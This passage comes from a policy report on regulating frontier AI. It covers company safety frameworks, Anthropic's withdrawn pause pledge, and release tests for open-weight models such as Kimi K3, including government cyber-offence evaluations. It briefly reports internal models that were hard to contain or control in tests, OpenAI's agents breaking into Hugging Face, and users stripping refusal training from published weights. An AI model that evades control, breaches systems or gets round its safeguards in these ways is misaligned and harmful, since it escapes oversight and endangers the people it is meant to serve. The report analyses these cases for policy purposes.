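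OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him, and the Midas Project noted that an earlier OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

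The public evidence weakens OpenAI's defence but does not establish a violation. The company explained its narrower reading of the framework in the safety report that accompanied the model, although it could have changed the framework beforehand. The exemption also depended on an ability that OpenAI could measure only indirectly. In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack.

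A law could reduce such disputes by requiring that ambiguous wording in a framework be read against the developer that wrote it, as courts often do with contracts. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the extra safeguards or amend its framework before release.

Companies can also reduce their legal exposure by publishing a second document. Just before S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a Frontier Compliance Framework for the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner than the policy because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May and said that its Preparedness Framework included practices beyond current legal requirements. It is not improper for a company to promise more than the law requires, but a regulator that can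 enforce only the legal document may have no remedy when the company breaks the stronger promise.

Gallagher proposes a system like financial accounting, where companies don't write the standards their auditors apply. In the United States, an expert nonprofit sets those standards under a federal agency's oversight. Dean Ball argues against fixed standards, saying the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know which are best. An expert body could update its standards faster than Congress could, though it would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable.

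### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic's original policy included the strongest promise of any major developer. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. Anthropic withdrew that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic says the overall danger depends on every developer, so if one careful company paused, the least careful ones could set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

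Whether this argument works depends on how rivals respond. Suppose three developers each have an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, for a combined risk of about 3%. If one pauses and nothing else changes, the combined risk falls to about 2%. But if each rival responds by taking on more customers and more risk, and its chance rises to 1.6%, the combined risk rises to about 3.2%. In this example, the pause increases the combined risk only if each rival's risk rises by about half or more. Anthropic has described how this could happen but hasn't published an estimate of how likely it is.

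Another reason, according to Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, is that a company that must stop when a model crosses a threshold is under "enormous" pressure to find that the model hasn't crossed it. Karnofsky didn't think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The problem would affect any rule that lets a company assess itself, so it is a good argument for outside assessors but a weaker one for removing the pause.

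The new policy replaces the general promise with narrower ones. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
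- **Every competitor at that level is careful.** If all of them can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will delay until it matches their protections.

Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one is careless, which is when the public might most want someone to stop. Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause in any circumstances and says it would strongly consider doing so, but this is not a commitment the public can rely on.

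OpenAI and Google also take rivals' behaviour into account. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

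The last condition provides little protection if the rival's safeguards are very weak. Suppose specialists need 40 hours to break OpenAI's safeguards and one hour to break the rival's. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they took only two hours to break and still be better protected than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether that condition is met.

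Anthropic has a stronger internal check. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. These procedures make it harder for Anthropic to relax its standards quietly, but they don't limit how far it may relax them.

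### Can a company defend imperfect safeguards and still demand a ban?

Anthropic said in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. The same week, it asked for a law that would let the government block unsafe models. These positions can look contradictory because every model the company sells is vulnerable to jailbreaks.

If the law tests residual risk, a developer can consistently admit that specialists will eventually find a jailbreak and support blocking a model that novices can easily use to build a weapon. Similarly, a carmaker can admit that any car can crash and still support a ban on cars with defective brakes. Anthropic would contradict itself only if it wanted regulators to treat any jailbreak of a rival's model as proof of danger while excusing jailbreaks of its own. Its June proposal would apply the same standard to all equally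 capable models from covered developers.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is also consistent with its demand for a law. If stopping alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds them all. Anthropic says in its policy that outside bodies should probably decide which developers must show that their models are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. Its October draft bill is less consistent with this reasoning, because it would not let the Commerce Department set a common standard for what counts as safe.

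Critics see self-interest in these proposals. Axios predicted in June that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. A large company can afford audits that would strain a smaller competitor, and a company that helps write the rules can set the limit just below its own performance.

Suppose specialists need 5 hours to break one company's safeguards, 40 for another's and 100 for a third's. If the second company proposes a minimum of 30 hours, its own model passes and the weakest rival's fails. The proposal might still be right, and legislators could check by asking how the company calculated 30 hours from the expected harm and whether it would accept 50 if a better estimate supported that number.

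The evidence on Anthropic's motives is mixed. Its proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would cover more of its own models than the 10²⁶ threshold in current state laws. Its October bill also covers much smaller harms than the catastrophes in Anthropic's own policy, which include existential threats and weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19. On the other hand, the bill would ease the law's burden on Anthropic by letting evaluators certify themselves and preventing states from suspending dangerous models.

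The company's warnings have also hurt its business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) carried a Financial Times analysis of statements by the companies and their chief executives, which found that Anthropic used words about risk, regulation or restrictions five times per 1,000 words in 2026, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. Some technologists blamed these warnings for the government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the warnings were only marketing, they worked badly in June, but a word count can't show whether the company believed them.

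OpenAI avoids some of this tension by asking for less. Its blueprint would make evaluations mandatory but leave the release decision with the developer, as OpenAI's own framework does. The two documents are consistent, but the blueprint offers little protection if a company misjudges its own model.

### What employees and critics said in November

On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly have models that are far more powerful than their public ones and that were hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

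OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. The article does not establish how many employees share these doubts or what test results they have seen. But they can access models that outsiders can't, so their concern is a good reason for an independent evaluator to examine those models.

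The report does not show that either company broke its policy. If a company withholds a model that is too dangerous to release, the release test has worked. It is harder to judge whether the company should be using the model at all. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development for Critical abilities, and Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones. A law that regulated only public releases would leave these precautions entirely to the companies.

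On November 18, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers also cite the February decision on pausing. The signers range from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development, and include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

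In its policy, Anthropic gives its standing answer to the charge of racing, that a careful company at the frontier can do more for safety than one that has dropped out. This could justify building dangerous models if the company's research and example reduce the risk by more than its competition adds, but nobody has measured either effect. The restricted release of Mythos Preview is better evidence of care, because it shows that Anthropic is sometimes willing to limit its sales when no law requires it to. However, one such decision doesn't show what the company would do if a rival were about to release an equally capable model.

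## Can the same test apply to models whose weights are public?

Anthropic could reserve Mythos Preview for selected organisations, and later switch Fable 5 off and on again, because it kept control of the weights. A developer that publishes its weights gives up both options. A release test that gives credit for safeguards is therefore harder for a downloadable model to pass than for a hosted one with the same abilities. In July 2026 the AI industry argued over whether such a test would amount to a ban.

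### Which safeguards survive publication

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring, classifiers and account bans depend on controlling access to a model. A developer therefore can't apply them to copies on other people's computers. Refusal training stays in the published weights, but users can often reverse it easily. The developer also can't recall the copies or fix weaknesses that people find in them later.

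In the earlier example, the limit on successful attacks that depend on a model's help was 1 in 10,000 a year. Five groups tried each year, and each had a 2% chance of getting past a hosted model's safeguards. If the weights are public, we assume that every group can remove them.

| What the model adds to an attack's chance of success | Yearly risk if hosted | Yearly risk if downloadable | Result |
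|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 percentage points | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | Both versions pass |
| 0.05 percentage points | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 400 | Only the hosted version passes |
| 1 percentage point | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 | Both versions fail |

The limit is the same for both versions, but the developer of the model in the middle row may release it only if they keep the weights private. The real difference between the versions could be larger, because more groups might try a model that nobody monitors.

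Publication also makes a regulator's mistakes permanent. Officials can approve a hosted model on incomplete evidence and suspend it later if someone discovers a serious jailbreak. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* describes a version of a Massachusetts bill, endorsed by Anthropic, that required independent tests every six months. If an open-weight model failed its second test, the state could warn people but couldn't get the weights back. Open-weight models therefore need a larger safety margin at the first test.

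### The dispute over Kimi K3

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights by July 27. The model came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distilling American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American models, although the government had no detailed safety standards for either.

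On July 24 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by 25 companies (Fortune, 2026). By August 2 it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). The signers concede that developers can't control weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

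OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, and Anthropic didn't sign. Critics, including David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Amodei replied in a July 27 post for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing to prevent misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

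Amodei asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks tests rather than assumptions should determine whether open models are more dangerous.

### Would a neutral test work as a ban?

Masnick (2026), in the Techdirt essay *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, warned that mandatory testing can turn into box-checking that only the largest companies can afford. Smaller developers would drop out, and the public would again depend on a few providers. He also asked why Amodei wanted a crackdown on distillation if tests would catch dangerous abilities however a model had acquired them. Amodei had given a separate reason, to keep China's government from catching up, but Masnick is right that this isn't an argument about the safety of open weights.

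An exemption for less capable models would address much of the complaint about cost. Amodei supports one that covers models from startups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), but says AI companies shouldn't set the threshold alone.

Even if tests were free, open-weight developers would still have a problem. If the government standards in the SAFE AI Act draft gave credit for classifiers and account monitoring, a hosted model could pass because of protections that no open-weight developer can offer. Unless Congress limited the draft's liability for unintended actions, a company that published weights might also have to pay for what a stranger's altered version did. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text when Sara Jacobs's office announced the outline in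 November.

Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that a developer's duties should reflect what it knows and controls. California followed this approach when it revised a law on checking users' ages. The revised law doesn't treat distributors as operating-system providers if their licences let people copy, redistribute and modify the software. Copying that exemption into a catastrophic-risk law would be a mistake, since it would excuse developers because they had given up control. Slater himself doesn't want open projects exempted from all regulation. His principle allows for testing before publication, when the developer still controls the weights, but counts against requiring the developer to police every copy afterwards.

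The main reply to Masnick is that models without dangerous abilities would pass. The first row of the table supports this, and most of the small, specialised models that businesses run themselves would pass too. But a neutral test would still limit how capable an open model can be, and the limit would matter more as open models improved. Unless developers found protections that users couldn't easily remove, the rule could ban the most capable open models, though it would not ban open weights as a category.

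### How capable are the leading open models?

Government testers have measured how close open models are to that limit in cybersecurity. AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. AISI used 70 short tasks and a few simulated networks. It considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

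CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23, four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights (CAISI, 2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

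The gap was wider when models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome was gaining the ability to run any code the model chose. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in an average of 20. The security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy of K3 and found it strong on bounded technical tasks, including several that involved browser exploitation and attacks across multiple computers (*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*).

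K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the results overstate what an ordinary user could get from those models. A criminal might find K3 more useful than a stronger hosted model that refuses. K3 can attack small, poorly defended networks on its own, but the simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that it could defeat well-defended ones. The assessment didn't cover biology.

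At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone who can't get a reliable attack from DeepSeek V4-Pro can make about 70 attempts for the price of one with Opus. K3, however, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes of memory even at one byte each, so most people who want to run it would have to rent servers. Cloud companies would then have some chance to notice misuse, though not on machines that attackers own.

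### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

A developer could make an open model safer by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its weights from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject, more than ten times as much as protections added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

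The result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee safety. By the usual estimate, training a model that size on another 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a millionth of the European coverage threshold. A well-funded group could afford far more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the conversation, as a search tool might. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters, so the result may not hold for it.

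Filtering is also difficult to do thoroughly. In a separate experiment in 2025, Anthropic filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and reduced a model's advantage over guessing on harmful questions by only about a third. A stricter filter can remove more dangerous material, but removing too much makes the model less useful to doctors and biologists.

Modular training is meant to work even when some of the data is mislabelled. It concentrates one kind of knowledge in a separate part of the network, which the developer can delete before publishing the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) used a version of this method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring that knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did after an older method that makes a finished model "unlearn"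 a subject. Amodei cites more recent modular research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising.

Both methods suit biology better than cybersecurity. A model can be a good general assistant without detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses, but finding and exploiting software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing those skills would take away much of the reason to download the model.

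### What a block would cost

The benefits that the letter's signers claim are real, but a release test would threaten some more than others. Competition and lower prices come largely from models that handle everyday work, and most of those would pass. So would many models that companies run locally because they can't send confidential data to a supplier. Research is a harder case because AISI's staff need access to weights for some safety studies, including those of the most dangerous models. A developer could give those models' weights to selected laboratories, but they might leak, as LLaMA's did.

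The Fable 5 suspension strengthened the case for user control. Zhipu AI launched GLM-5.2 one day after Fable 5 went offline and cited the suspension order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, according to The Next Web. Someone who has already downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer or the US government does later. Hospitals benefit from that permanence, but no rule can give it to them without also giving it to criminals, who could use the model to cause harm.

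The signers' best argument for releasing models with dangerous abilities is that they help with defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, closed American tools refused to analyse the attackers' code, so the investigators used GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that commercial models regularly refuse authorised security tests. But these cases also support giving vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions, which the firm thinks is probably the better answer.

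Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and gives biology as his example. The case for publishing a model's weights, like the case for giving defenders early access, is much weaker if the model has dangerous biological abilities than if it finds software flaws.

### Copies from other countries

The strongest open models in the government tests are Chinese. If Congress blocked an American open-weight model with the same abilities as K3, anyone could download K3 instead. The United States could forbid American companies to host or sell a Chinese model, but it couldn't remove copies from computers abroad, and criminals would ignore the ban. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China's government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest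 too.

Until then, the value of a national block depends on which country would publish first. If an American company is about to release the first open model with a dangerous ability, a block gives defenders time to prepare before a foreign developer catches up. If an equivalent model is already available for download, a block mostly costs American developers business.

The time before an open model matches Mythos Preview may be short. Mythos appeared in April 2026, so a gap of four to seven months would have put an equally capable open model between August and November. But AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would repeat Mythos's jump, and K3 was still well behind in July.

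### What the rule would have to say

A law that covers both kinds of release should first specify which version the regulator tests. For a hosted model, that is the whole deployment, including classifiers and access controls. For an open-weight model, it is the published weights, without any protection that exists only on the developer's servers. Moonshot's schedule suggests that a developer could offer the model as a hosted service first, and a regulator could finish its tests before the developer published the weights. The Kimi K3 assessment took only a week from the model's release, but it was preliminary, and a longer period would be justified because nobody can reverse the publication of weights.

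The rule also has to state how much alteration to assume. Testing only the original file would be too lenient because anyone can retrain it, but assuming unlimited retraining would be too strict, since a group with enough money could teach almost any model almost anything. Officials could set a budget, for example $100,000 of computing and three months of work by five specialists, who could also give the model search tools and relevant documents. The model would pass if its dangerous abilities stayed below the limit after that work. Developers would then have a reason to invest in data filtering and modular training, because protections that survived the test would help their models pass. If someone later spent far more and created a dangerous version, the law could hold that person responsible for releasing it.

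Finally, the rule needs to specify what happens once an open model crosses the threshold, wherever it comes from. Officials could publish a finding that the ability is now freely available, then allow other models with the same ability unless they add significantly to the danger. The finding should cover one specific ability, so that a downloadable model that finds software flaws can't be used to justify publishing one that designs viruses. It should also rest on tests of what attackers can do with the model, because its developer's rivals would benefit from an exaggerated result.

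Such a finding would also affect hosted models. Once an open model can plan an attack on a hospital network, a jailbreak that unlocks the same help from Fable 5 would drop to the lowest level of Anthropic's severity scale, even though hospitals would be in more danger than before. The government would then reduce the risk more by helping hospitals fix their systems than by tightening the rules for Fable 5.
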